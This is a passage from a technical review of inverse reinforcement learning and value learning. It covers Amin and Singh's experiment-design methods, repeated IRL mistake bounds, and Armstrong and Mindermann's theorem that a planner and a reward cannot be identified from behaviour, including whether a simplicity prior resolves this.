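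In the three-state example, one contest is enough. The agent's original behaviour has already shown that no state is better than C, so the experimenter only needs to pair A with B. The agent goes to B, so A is the worst state and the canonical form must be (0, b, 1) for some b between 0 and 1. A machine that has to act for the agent after the door closes should therefore go to B, whatever the value of b.

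In the second stage, the experimenter measures each remaining state against the best and the worst. In B, the agent can now either stay or take a gamble that moves it permanently to A with probability α or to C with probability 1 − α. Staying earns b per step, and the gamble earns an average of 1 − α per step once the agent has landed. Taking the gamble therefore shows that b is at most 1 − α, and staying shows that b is at least 1 − α. The experimenter can use these choices to estimate b by binary search, halving the interval each time. For the true value of 0.3, the search begins as follows.

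| Probability of landing in A | Average reward per step after the gamble | Agent's choice | Range left for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 |

The midpoint of the last range is 0.3125, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.0625.

Each remaining state can have its own gamble in the same experiment, so this stage takes about log₂(1/ε) experiments however many states there are. The two stages together take O(log(d/ε)) experiments. With 100 states and an error of at most 0.01, that means 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles, or 21 in all. With a million states and the same error bound, the total would be 47.

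The contests reveal only how the states rank by reward, while the gambles also reveal how far apart those rewards are, because an agent that maximises its expected return must weigh each outcome by its probability. Economists have long used similar techniques to elicit people's utilities by asking questions, but the experimenter here learns only from what the agent does.

The method shows that the ambiguity Ng and Russell described comes from using a single environment and is not inherent in observing optimal behaviour. But it is demanding in practice, because the observer must see what the agent would do in every state and be able to set the probability of its moving from any state to any other. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume that an experimenter has this much control.

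### When the choice of environments is limited

A psychologist can put walls in a maze but cannot make a mouse jump from one corner to the opposite one, or set the probability of that jump to 0.625. Walls can partly substitute for gambles, though, because they create delay. In one of Amin and Singh's illustrations, an agent in a grid takes the shortest route to a square x. This leaves open whether y, a square on the way, is worthless or just worth less than x. The experimenter then builds walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y and stays. If x is exactly seven steps farther away than y, the discount factor is 0.9 and the other squares are worth nothing, this choice shows that y is worth at least 0.9⁷, or 48%, of x.

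An experimenter with a fixed list of possible environments would learn as much as possible by trying them all, but each trial takes time, so the order matters. Amin and Singh measure progress by the volume of the set of reward functions still consistent with the agent's behaviour. Their greedy rule picks the environment that would remove the most volume if the agent behaved in the least informative way possible there.

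In the three-state example, the rewards consistent with the first observation fill 31.7% of the cube of possible rewards. Suppose the experimenter can make one of three changes.

| Change | What the agent reveals by leaving A | Candidates excluded in the least informative case |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from A leads straight to C | a ≤ c | none |
| Moving from B to C works half the time | a ≤ 0.18b + 0.82c | 4% |
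| The door from B to C closes | a ≤ b | 47% |

Adding the shortcut to C would reveal nothing, because the experimenter already knows how the agent would respond. Under the greedy rule, the experimenter closes the door instead. The agent then moves from A to B, which leaves only the sixth of the cube where A is the worst state and C the best.

The greedy rule looks only one step ahead, which would be a mistake in many problems, but it does fairly well here because the volume removed is a *submodular* function of the experiments, meaning it has diminishing returns. An experiment removes the rewards in the current consistent set that are incompatible with what the agent does. Further experiments can only shrink this set, so the same experiment with the same outcome never removes more later than it would have earlier.

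This property bounds the number of rounds the greedy rule needs. Let OPT_n be the largest volume that any strategy is guaranteed to remove with n experiments, and suppose the greedy rule has removed less so far. Then some environment is guaranteed to close at least 1/n of the gap between the volume removed and OPT_n. Otherwise, every environment would have a possible outcome that closed less than 1/n of the gap, and because of diminishing returns, any n of those outcomes together would fail to close it. That would contradict the definition of OPT_n. Each greedy round therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/n of the gap, so after B rounds at most e^(−B/n) × OPT_n is left. The rule comes within ε of OPT_n after n ln(OPT_n/ε) rounds. If n is 3 and ε is 1% of the starting volume, 14 rounds are always enough.

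But volume is a poor measure of knowledge when there are many states. In a problem with 100 states, removing 99% of the volume may still leave each state's reward with 95.5% of its original range, because 0.955^100 is about 0.01. The bound also compares the greedy rule only with other ways of choosing environments from the same list. If no environment on the list can separate two reward functions, both remain in the consistent set regardless of the order of the experiments.

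### The maze experiment

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on 10 × 10 grids in which the experimenter could place walls. One randomly chosen square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the other 94 had none. The discount factor was 0.8. The observer had to infer which squares had rewards and how large those rewards were relative to each other. The error was the largest mistake in the inferred reward for any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

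For comparison, Amin and Singh took 100 random mazes and applied Ng and Russell's linear programme to each one alone, with ten settings of the penalty λ. Even the best combination of maze and penalty gave an error above 5, more than half the largest reward. Three other methods built a new maze in each round. The first placed each wall with probability 0.5. The second kept that probability on average but varied the density of walls by row and column, which produced more diverse mazes. The third, the greedy method, drew ten of these more diverse mazes and chose the best. Amin and Singh could not compute the volumes exactly, so they estimated them from 1,000 rewards sampled from the consistent set.

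When the observer saw the whole policy, the greedy method's error after 25 rounds was 0.27 (standard error 0.03), compared with 0.97 (standard error 0.24) for the better of the two random methods. The greedy method needed only 16 rounds to match that random method's result. It was still improving at the end, while the random methods seemed to have stalled.

An estimate that got the large reward exactly right but missed one of the small ones would have an error of 1, about the same as the random methods' error. The greedy method's advantage is therefore in recovering the small rewards. To make the agent prefer a square worth 1 to one worth 10 at this discount factor, the maze must put the more valuable square at least 11 steps farther away, since 0.8¹¹ is about 0.09. Random walls seldom create such a long detour in the right place, which may be why the random methods stalled.

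The figure of 0.27 depends on both the experiments and the rule used to choose a reward afterwards. Many rewards still fit after the last round, and Amin and Singh chose one with a version of Ng and Russell's programme, using a penalty of 0.5. They report that smaller penalties gave similar results, but that the programme began to return zero at a penalty of about 1. This rule favours sparse rewards and resolved part of the remaining ambiguity, in a test where the reward was sparse.

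Later work has also questioned whether volume is the right target. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead. For each environment, they find the policy that does best on average under the observer's current beliefs and calculate its expected loss of return due to uncertainty in those beliefs. They collect the next demonstration where this loss is greatest, so they don't use demonstrations to learn about rewards that could never affect a decision.

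Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this on a maze task with three goals and several strips of lava, using a simulated expert that sometimes made mistakes. After two runs in each of three mazes, their method had located all three goals and the lava. An observer who watched the expert in one fixed maze found only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to visit the others. Random mazes also left some goals undiscovered. Some of these mazes had no solution, so the expert's behaviour in them revealed nothing.

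Amin and Singh's second set of tests gives weaker support for choosing environments carefully. They tested the learner on four simulated control tasks, in environments where it had never seen the expert act, and scaled the scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

| Task | One environment | Several, chosen at random | Several, chosen by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
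| Swimming robot | 44 | 53 | 69 |
| Hopping robot | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| Running robot | 16 | 40 | 35 |

All the methods received the same number of demonstrations. In the last two tasks, most of the benefit came from seeing several environments, and choosing them carefully added nothing measurable. An experimenter who cannot compute the best next environment may still benefit considerably from using several different ones.

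Sometimes the observer can change the environment by acting. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner is one of the players, and its strategies create the different environments in which it observes another player's responses.

### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built on the unpublished 2016 paper but changed the problem. The learner now acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks, and the person's reward combines a known part specific to each task, such as a reward for parking a car, with an unknown part that stays the same in every task. The unknown part covers general concerns, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

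The known part of the reward fixes the scale. Doubling only the unknown part would change its size relative to the reward for parking, and so could change behaviour. Two rewards for the unknown part are therefore equivalent only if they differ by a constant. This makes the strength of the person's concerns identifiable, whereas the canonical form discarded it.

When the learner can choose the tasks, it can use task rewards instead of gambles. Let A be a reference state with reward 0, and let the person in B either stay or move to A for good. With a task reward of −0.5 in B, staying is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 per step, so the person leaves. With −0.25, staying is worth 0.05, so the person stays. With −0.375, it is worth −0.075, so the person leaves. These choices place B's reward between 0.25 and 0.375, the same range as before, but now in the units of the task reward. The learner can run this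 search for every state at once and needs no tournament first, so O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations are enough regardless of the number of states. This method adds the assumption that people add the task reward to their own concerns exactly as stated.

Usually the learner cannot choose its tasks. In that case it proposes a policy for each task as it arrives, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal would lose more than ε. Amin and colleagues prove a limit on the number of such mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake shows that the truth lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With d unknown rewards, this multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). Since no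 cut ever removes a small region around the true reward, the volume cannot shrink for ever, and the mistakes must stop. The total is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

which is O(d² log(d/ε)). For the three-state example d is 2, because A serves as the reference, and with ε = 0.1 the limit is 48 mistakes. For 100 states it is about 118,500, which would be little comfort to the person supervising.

Amin and colleagues also show that any algorithm must make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. Their adversary goes through the states in turn and sets each task reward so that the learner has about an even chance of being wrong. This lower bound is roughly a factor of d below the upper bound, so a better algorithm may exist.

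If the person demonstrates single runs instead of complete policies, the limit grows by a further factor of about 1/ε². The person must also start each run from the state where the learner went wrong, because a run from the usual starting point might never reach that state and so might give no information about the mistake.

Even if the number of mistakes is bounded, the learner may not find the reward. If the same task arrives every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never err again, although it still cannot tell whether the person prefers A or B. As with imitation in a fixed environment, this ignorance does no harm until the task changes. Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could make the learner err again, it has found the reward to within ε. A learner that does not choose its tasks cannot ensure that it reaches this point.

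They also consider a learner that can choose the task rewards but not the environment. What it can learn then depends on how much the available policies differ in where they spend their time. If the person starts in A and the door from B to C is closed, no policy reaches C, so no task reward can reveal what C is worth. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a teacher who shows a learner what to value. If the behaviours possible in an environment do not differ in every respect that matters to the reward, even unlimited, idealised feedback there leaves some ambiguity. Some environments are therefore better for teaching than others. In one pair from the paper, a reward learned in the first environment works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first.

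### The assumption of an optimal agent with a fixed reward

Amin and Singh's results, like those of Amin and colleagues, assume that the agent or person is optimal in every environment and that the unknown reward stays the same across environments. Both assumptions become harder to satisfy as the number of experiments grows. A mouse may well take the best route through a familiar maze, but it must first explore one that the experimenter has just rebuilt. And if it has found food in three mazes, it may want food less in the fourth.

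Binary search is especially vulnerable to changes in the reward, because it never returns to a range it has ruled out. Suppose B is worth 0.6 to the agent during the first gamble and 0.3 from then on. The agent turns down the first gamble, an even chance of A or C, and stays in B, so the experimenter concludes that b is at least 0.5. The agent takes every later gamble, so the estimate settles at 0.5, a value that B never had but that no observation contradicts. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ambiguity can arise at every step when the reward can vary over time. The paper proposes assuming more about the reward to address this, for instance that it changes only a few times.

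An experimenter who suspected such a change could repeat the first gamble and see whether the agent still chose to stay. Repetition does not help if the agent makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the agent's reward is (0, 0.3, 1), but it acts as if landing in A were only half as likely as it really is. It will take every gamble that the search offers, because it treats even a near-certainty of A as roughly an even chance of A or C. After seven gambles the experimenter concludes that B is worth less than 0.01. The agent's choices are all optimal for the reward (0, 0.005, 1), and repeating the gambles would produce the same choices.

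## Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018: when the agent's planning is unknown

People often make systematic mistakes, such as misjudging gambles, and a method that assumes the agent is optimal has to attribute each mistake to the agent's preferences.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses anchoring as an example in *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*. Researchers asked American students whether they would buy a product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked what they would actually pay. The irrelevant digits strongly affected the answers. Armstrong imagines people who value a keyboard at $25 and make offers that vary randomly around that figure, with a standard deviation of $5. If they first hear a number s, their offers centre on ¾ × $25 + ¼ × s instead. With s averaging about 50, the average offer is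 about $31.25.

Random error alone cannot explain this. If people valued the keyboard at $25 and made noisy offers, the average of 25 offers would have a standard error of $1, so a gap of $6.25 would be very unlikely. Either people value the keyboard at $25 and anchoring distorts their offers, or they value it at $18.75 + s/4 and have no bias. Each offer is equally probable under both explanations, so more offers would not help us tell them apart. Under a method that assumes noisily rational choice, only the second explanation is possible. The inferred value for someone whose number ends in 80 is then $38.75, and if the true value is $25, a machine shopping for that person would overpay by up to $13.75.

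The same thing can happen in the three-state example. Suppose an agent with the reward (0, 0.3, 1) stays in B out of habit on 80% of the occasions when it could leave. An observer who assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value will infer from the four-to-one odds that the value of staying is ln 4, or 1.39, higher than that of leaving. Assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards, the observer will conclude that B gives 0.15 more reward per step than C, when it actually gives 0.7 less. More data would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that treating a systematically irrational person as noisily rational can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

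### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano had already stated the difficulty simply in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a post on his blog about controlling AI. He supposes that the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer then has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

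Predictive accuracy, the usual standard for a model, doesn't show which of a person's actions are mistakes. Two models can divide the same behaviour differently into wants and mistakes and still predict it equally well, as with the keyboard. A machine with a model that predicts a person perfectly can copy that person, but to improve on them it also needs a model of their mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair".

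Christiano also doubts that anyone could write the error model down, since he thinks that would be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. Discovering what the brain optimises might not help either. He suggests that the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean when they ask what someone wants. In narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, people are close enough to rational for a simple error model to work. He doesn't expect this to carry over to designing a city or running a company.

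### Planners and compatible pairs

Christiano argues that the problem is hard but does not prove it. Armstrong went further in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, which begins with an agent with two buttons. The agent starts by pressing the first button and switches to the other whenever an outsider presses a third button, X. That is its whole algorithm, and Armstrong asks what it wants. Perhaps it wants to press the first button, and X is coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and X frees it from annoying social obligations. Or X may change its tastes, in which case it always does what it wants.

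Some readers of the post thought the device was too simple for the question to apply. One compared it to a retractable pen, which also changes what it does when someone presses a button, though nobody asks about its values. Armstrong answered that many human values similarly shift with circumstances, and that we often don't know whether those circumstances are relevant.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned the argument into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which they presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. They define a *planner* p as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and errors. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the policy observation setting, so the observer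 has nothing more to learn by watching the agent in that environment.

Ng and Russell's theorem describes the set of rewards compatible with an optimal planner, and other planners give different sets. For different planners, the table shows which rewards (a, b, c) in the three-state example are compatible with always moving, and what share of the cube of rewards between 0 and 1 they fill. Ties count as compatible.

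| Planner | Compatible rewards | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises return | b ≤ c and a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c | 31.7% |
| Goes to a neighbouring state if its reward is higher | a ≤ b ≤ c | 16.7% |
| Minimises return (anti-rational) | b ≥ c and a ≥ 0.1b + 0.9c | 31.7% |
| Always moves, whatever the reward | any | 100% |

The reward function (0.5, 0, 1) fits the behaviour if the agent is optimal, but not if it uses the short-sighted planner in the second row. With the anti-rational planner, C is the worst state instead of the best.

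Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the last row. For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This holds because p can be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The theorem also states that if a planner can produce π, some reward makes it do so, which is true by definition. Compatibility with the observed behaviour therefore rules out no rewards, and it rules out only planners that could never produce that behaviour.

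The same gap appears in a Bayesian calculation. To update beliefs about the reward, the observer needs the probability of the policy under each candidate,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over planners p.

This expression cannot be evaluated without a prior P(p) over planners. The Bayesian methods described earlier avoided the problem by assigning probability 1 to a single planner.

Planners that ignore their reward are implausible, but excluding them does not remove much of the ambiguity. An agent might maximise its return but mistake A for C and C for A when judging rewards. With the reward (1, 0.3, 0), it acts as an optimal agent with (0, 0.3, 1) would, and always moves. This planner responds to its reward and behaves like someone with a false belief. For any other reward, we can construct a similar planner that misjudges each state by a fixed amount, with the amounts chosen so that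 the agent acts as if its reward were (0, 0.3, 1).

### The degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs that trivially reproduce any policy π. The first combines the *indifferent planner*, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero.

The second pair uses a *greedy planner*, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other, so an agent with this pair wants only to act as it already does.

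The third pair negates both parts of the second. They define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so the *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Since (−p)(−R) = p(R), negating both parts of any compatible pair gives another compatible pair. For the agent that always moves, the three pairs look like this.

| | Indifferent planner, zero reward | Greedy planner, R_π | Anti-greedy planner, −R_π |
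|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for moving from A to B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Reward for staying in B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for moving from B to C | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Reward for staying in C | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Agent's return from A | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Best possible return from A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent's regret | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first two pairs therefore imply that the agent never makes a mistake, while the third implies that it picks the worst option whenever it has a choice. A machine that accepted the first pair would have no reason to do anything in particular for the agent. If it accepted the second, it would copy the agent. If it accepted the third, it would keep the agent in A, a loss of 8.37 under the true reward.

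The greedy pair works only if rewards can depend on actions. Ng and Russell, and Amin and Singh, use rewards that depend only on the state, which give a greedy planner no basis for choosing between staying in B and leaving it. We can fix this by having each state also record the last action, but the reward then arrives one step later, so the planner must look one step ahead.

The theorem does not need action rewards, because the indifferent planner works with any kind of reward. The negation does not need them either. If the true pair is the optimal planner with (0, 0.3, 1), then the anti-rational planner with (0, −0.3, −1) produces the same behaviour. Under this second pair, C has the lowest reward and the agent goes there as fast as it can.

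### How much a machine could lose

To assess how much harm can result when every reward is compatible with a person's behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2017). It considers a machine whose reward signal may be wrong in some states, such as a household robot that receives full reward for standing in the shower. If any corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the shower is good and baking cakes is bad, or the reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's policy as a corrupted version of the optimal one, which leaves a machine equally unable to identify the true reward.

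The argument compares a reward R with its negative, −R. Let V be the return of the machine's policy under R, and let M and m be the highest and lowest returns that any policy could get. The machine's regret under R is M − V. Under −R every return changes sign, so the best possible return is −m, the machine gets −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. The largest regret possible under R is also M − m. Suppose R is a reward that makes this as large as it can be. The agent's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, so whatever policy the machine follows, its regret could be at least half the worst possible.

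The machine is again in A, and the door between B and C has closed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reversed reward is 1 − R, and the proof works the same way. Staying has a regret of 9 if the reward is (0, 1, 1), and going has a regret of 9 if it is (1, 0, 1). A machine that tosses a fair coin once and then sticks to the result has an expected regret of at most 4.5, exactly half as much. Going to B no longer has the small advantage it had when the observer could assume an optimal agent.

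Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal" in their introduction and almost arbitrary later. The borrowed bound is only half the maximum, so it does not justify "near-maximal". But a stronger claim is true in their own setting, where policies never randomise and the reward for each action is between −1 and 1. Whatever policy the machine follows, one compatible reward gives −1 to every action it takes and 1 to every other action. In the three-state example, a machine that always moves from A could then get −10 when staying would have earned 10. Its regret is 20, the largest possible at a discount factor of 0.9.

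Randomising helps only when there are few actions. If every state offers n actions, any policy must give at least one action in each state a probability of 1/n or less. The true reward might be 1 for that action and −1 for all the others, in which case the machine loses at least 1 − 1/n of the maximum. This is half with two actions, as in the general bound, but 90% with ten. "Near-maximal" is therefore a fair description of the loss in most realistic problems, though a machine that never randomises can lose the full maximum.

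The bound also applies to copying the person. Abbeel and Ng's method achieves about the same return as the demonstrator under the true reward, but if the demonstrator may be anti-rational, that could be the lowest return available. All these figures are worst cases and do not mean that a large loss is likely. Someone who thought (0, 0.3, 1) far more probable than its negative would expect to lose little by trusting it, but that confidence would have to come from something other than the observed behaviour.

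### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's is-ought problem. Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. Here, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought", and no reward function follows from behaviour without an assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*.

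The argument is similar in logical form to Hume's, but what a person wants is ordinarily a fact about that person. Whether a mouse is looking for food or shelter is a different question from what it ought to do. Inferring its motive from its movements is like inferring a disease from its symptoms, where several causes may produce the same evidence, but another kind of evidence, perhaps from inside the brain, might settle the matter. By contrast, if Hume is right, no further fact can take us from "is" to "ought". A commenter on Armstrong's later post *Is my result wrong?* makes a related objection, that the mathematics does not connect "values" with anything observable. A definition that did so would restrict the compatible pairs, but someone would still have to defend it.

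The parallel is better where the question is what should count as a mistake. We know everything about the agent with the two buttons, yet we can still describe X as coercion, liberation or a change of taste, with no hidden fact left to decide between them. Armstrong gives a less artificial example in reply to a reader who suggested studying chess programs with unusual preferences. If a program goes out of its way to keep its bishops, its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and its estimate of what bishops are worth may be badly programmed. We could read the number it assigns to a bishop in its code, but whether that number is a goal or an error depends on the standard by which we judge the program. Another reader, commenting on a republished version of Armstrong's first post, concluded that an agent not built from a planner and a reward has no true decomposition into the two,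 only more and less useful ones.

The is-ought gap more often comes up at a later stage, in going from what people want to what they ought to do. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the argument that we cannot work out what we ought to do by studying what people do or believe, so learning from people's choices cannot by itself make an AI ethical. That argument would apply even if we knew exactly what everyone wanted, because people can want things they ought not to have. Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty arises earlier, in finding out what people want, and someone who rejected Hume's view of ethics would still face it.

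Assumptions about mistakes can be so familiar that they are hard to notice. The reader who doubted that there is a true decomposition also argued that a single observation ruled out the anti-rational pairs, because he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. But the anti-rational pairs also predict the sandwich, since they describe a man who wanted to stab himself and did the opposite. We reject them because we already believe he had no such wish. Armstrong agreed that such judgements can exclude particular rewards, but thought that finding the right one would take a great many of them. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

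## Does preferring simple explanations help?

Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points, and they place the eleventh differently. If a straight line fits, scientists choose it, and they usually predict well. So an observer can learn even when many explanations fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann note that learning theory has "no free lunch" theorems, in which no method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Researchers generally get around this limit by giving simpler hypotheses more weight from the start.

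A preference for simplicity, or Occam's razor, might also rule out the unwanted planner-reward pairs and leave something sensible. The planner that mistakes A for C and C for A is an optimal planner with a needless complication, and the indifferent planner seems to need a huge table of actions. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong admits that he hoped at first that simplicity would work.

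### Measuring simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* (K) of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million because no much shorter program will reproduce it. For a planner or a reward function, the program must compute the right output for every input. A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis an initial weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight, and 20 extra bits reduce it to about a millionth.

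Program length depends on the programming language, but a program in one language will run in another if we put an interpreter in front of it. An object's complexities in the two languages therefore differ by at most the length of an interpreter. Because this bound is the same for every object, *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) treats complexity as a property of the object itself. This is reasonable for very long objects, but if two objects differ in complexity by less than the bound, the choice of language can decide which is simpler.

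The constant can also be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a language designed so that the program "0" outputs the *intended pair*, the planner and reward that people would accept as a sensible account of someone's wants and mistakes. Every other pair needs an extremely long program in that language. Their argument therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, but how to define "reasonable" is an open problem.

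No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits. Writing the number one million takes only about 20 bits, so this longer program would be far shorter than a million bits. Yet it would output a string that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. We can show that an object is simple by finding a short program for it, but we have no general way to confirm that no shorter one exists. An observer could therefore never apply this version of Occam's razor exactly, but we can still ask whether it would work if they could.

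### Why the degenerate pairs are simple

For example, an agent might always take the shortest route to one square, x, in a maze with 10,000 squares and four possible moves from each. The observer knows the maze. Written as a table, the agent's policy takes 2 bits per square, or 20,000 bits. If a program for finding shortest routes takes 1,000 bits and specifying x takes another 14, an optimal planner with a reward at x takes about 1,014 bits.

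The indifferent planner does not need the table to produce the right policy. Its program can contain the whole program for the intended pair, plus an instruction to return the resulting policy whatever reward it is given. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the indifferent planner and its zero reward together take 1,034 bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this with six operations, each of which should take only a short program in any reasonable language.

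| Operation | Starts with | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the zero reward | planner p | (p, 0) |
| Attach the greedy planner | reward R | (greedy planner, R) |
| Apply the planner to the reward | pair (p, R) | policy p(R) |
| Negate both parts | pair (p, R) | (−p, −R) |
| Build an indifferent planner | policy π | a planner that always returns π |
| Build a matching reward | policy π | R_π, which rewards only the actions π takes |

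The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop over the actions that stores the best one so far. We can chain these operations to turn any compatible pair into any of the three degenerate pairs. To get the indifferent pair, we apply the planner to the reward, build an indifferent planner from the resulting policy and pair that planner with the zero reward.

A language is *c-reasonable* if these three conversions, and negating both parts, each add at most c bits to the complexity of a pair. Every general-purpose language is c-reasonable for some c, because each conversion has a program of finite length, but for the rigged language c has to be very large.

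To prove the first proposition, let (p, R) be the simplest pair compatible with the observed policy. Converting it into the indifferent pair adds at most c bits, so the indifferent pair is within c bits of the minimum complexity. The same argument applies to the other two degenerate pairs.

The second proposition is that the complexities of (p, R) and the reversed pair (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits. Negating both parts of either pair gives the other and adds at most c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity cannot distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative.

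That conclusion is a little too strong, because the propositions show only that a simplicity prior can favour the intended pair over a degenerate pair, or over its own negative, by at most c bits. In the maze, the intended pair is the simplest of those we have considered, and its 20-bit advantage makes it about a million times as probable as the indifferent pair. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that c be "intuitively low enough", but a difference of bits that looks small in program length can make a large difference in probability.

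An advantage this small may still depend on the language. If the language has a built-in command for maximising, the intended pair needs no minus signs, while the reversed pair needs two, one to turn the maximiser into a minimiser and one to reverse the reward. If the built-in command minimises instead, which would suit engineers in optimal control, who work with cost functions, each pair needs one minus sign. The intended pair needs it to make the planner maximise, and the reversed pair needs it to reverse the reward. The advantage disappears even though the agent has not changed, so it would be rash to let a machine choose between two opposite goals on this basis.

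### Other measures of simplicity

According to an editor's note to a republished version of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and is only suggestive for the complexity penalties that machine-learning systems use in practice. A different measure of complexity might therefore do better.

One complaint about the degenerate pairs is that they waste time. To find the best action, the greedy planner evaluates R_π for every action, and each evaluation runs the whole policy. In the maze, it runs the policy four times to make one move. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that count the running time t as well as the lengths of the programs for the planner and the reward:

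Kt = length of p + length of R + log t

KT = length of p + length of R + t

Neither measure removes the indifferent pair, which takes barely longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair also does well on the first measure, where running the policy four times instead of once adds only 2 bits. It could do badly on the second, because if the policy takes a million steps to compute, the repetition adds three million to the total. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the program that computes the reward. If that program just runs a policy and rewards agreement with it, the planner runs the policy once and takes the action it gives. This changes the definition of a planner, which was supposed to respond to the reward and not to its code, but the argument depends little on this change because the indifferent pair doesn't need it.

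Counting a program's running time as well as its length would address a separate problem. A very short program might simulate a whole universe until some creature in it happens to write out a given person's policy. Under plain Kolmogorov complexity, this program could be the simplest explanation of that person's behaviour. Counting running time would exclude it, but the indifferent pair would remain.

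Others have suggested limiting the complexity of the reward alone or of the planner alone. A limit on the reward still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and a limit on the planner still allows the greedy pair, whose planner is only a loop. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann answer that we could then split the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each. In the three-state example, the planner could be greedy in A and always move in B, with a reward of 1 for leaving A and nothing else. This pair divides the complexity between planner and reward, but it implies that the agent does not care about reaching C. They add that most such proposals they have heard come from a wish to avoid the theorem rather than from an understanding of what planners and rewards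 are like.

A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* made a more principled suggestion, that the reward should be simple and the planner should be good at obtaining it. This excludes the indifferent pair, whose planner ignores its reward, and the anti-rational pairs, whose planners do worse than chance. But the commenter soon noticed that this rule tends to pick out simple means instead of ends. If someone saves for years to send a child to university, "wants money" is a shorter description than the truth and fits most of what the person does. Another reader asked what would happen if people were unknowingly making a disaster more likely than random actions would. A machine using this rule might then conclude that they wanted the disaster.

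A related idea is to compare the complexity of the goal with that of the behaviour. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* points out that the simplest reward for which a behaviour is optimal is never much more complex than the behaviour, because R_π is always available, but may be far simpler. A goal much simpler than the behaviour would suggest that the agent really has that goal. R_π is about as complex as the behaviour, so it would fail this test.

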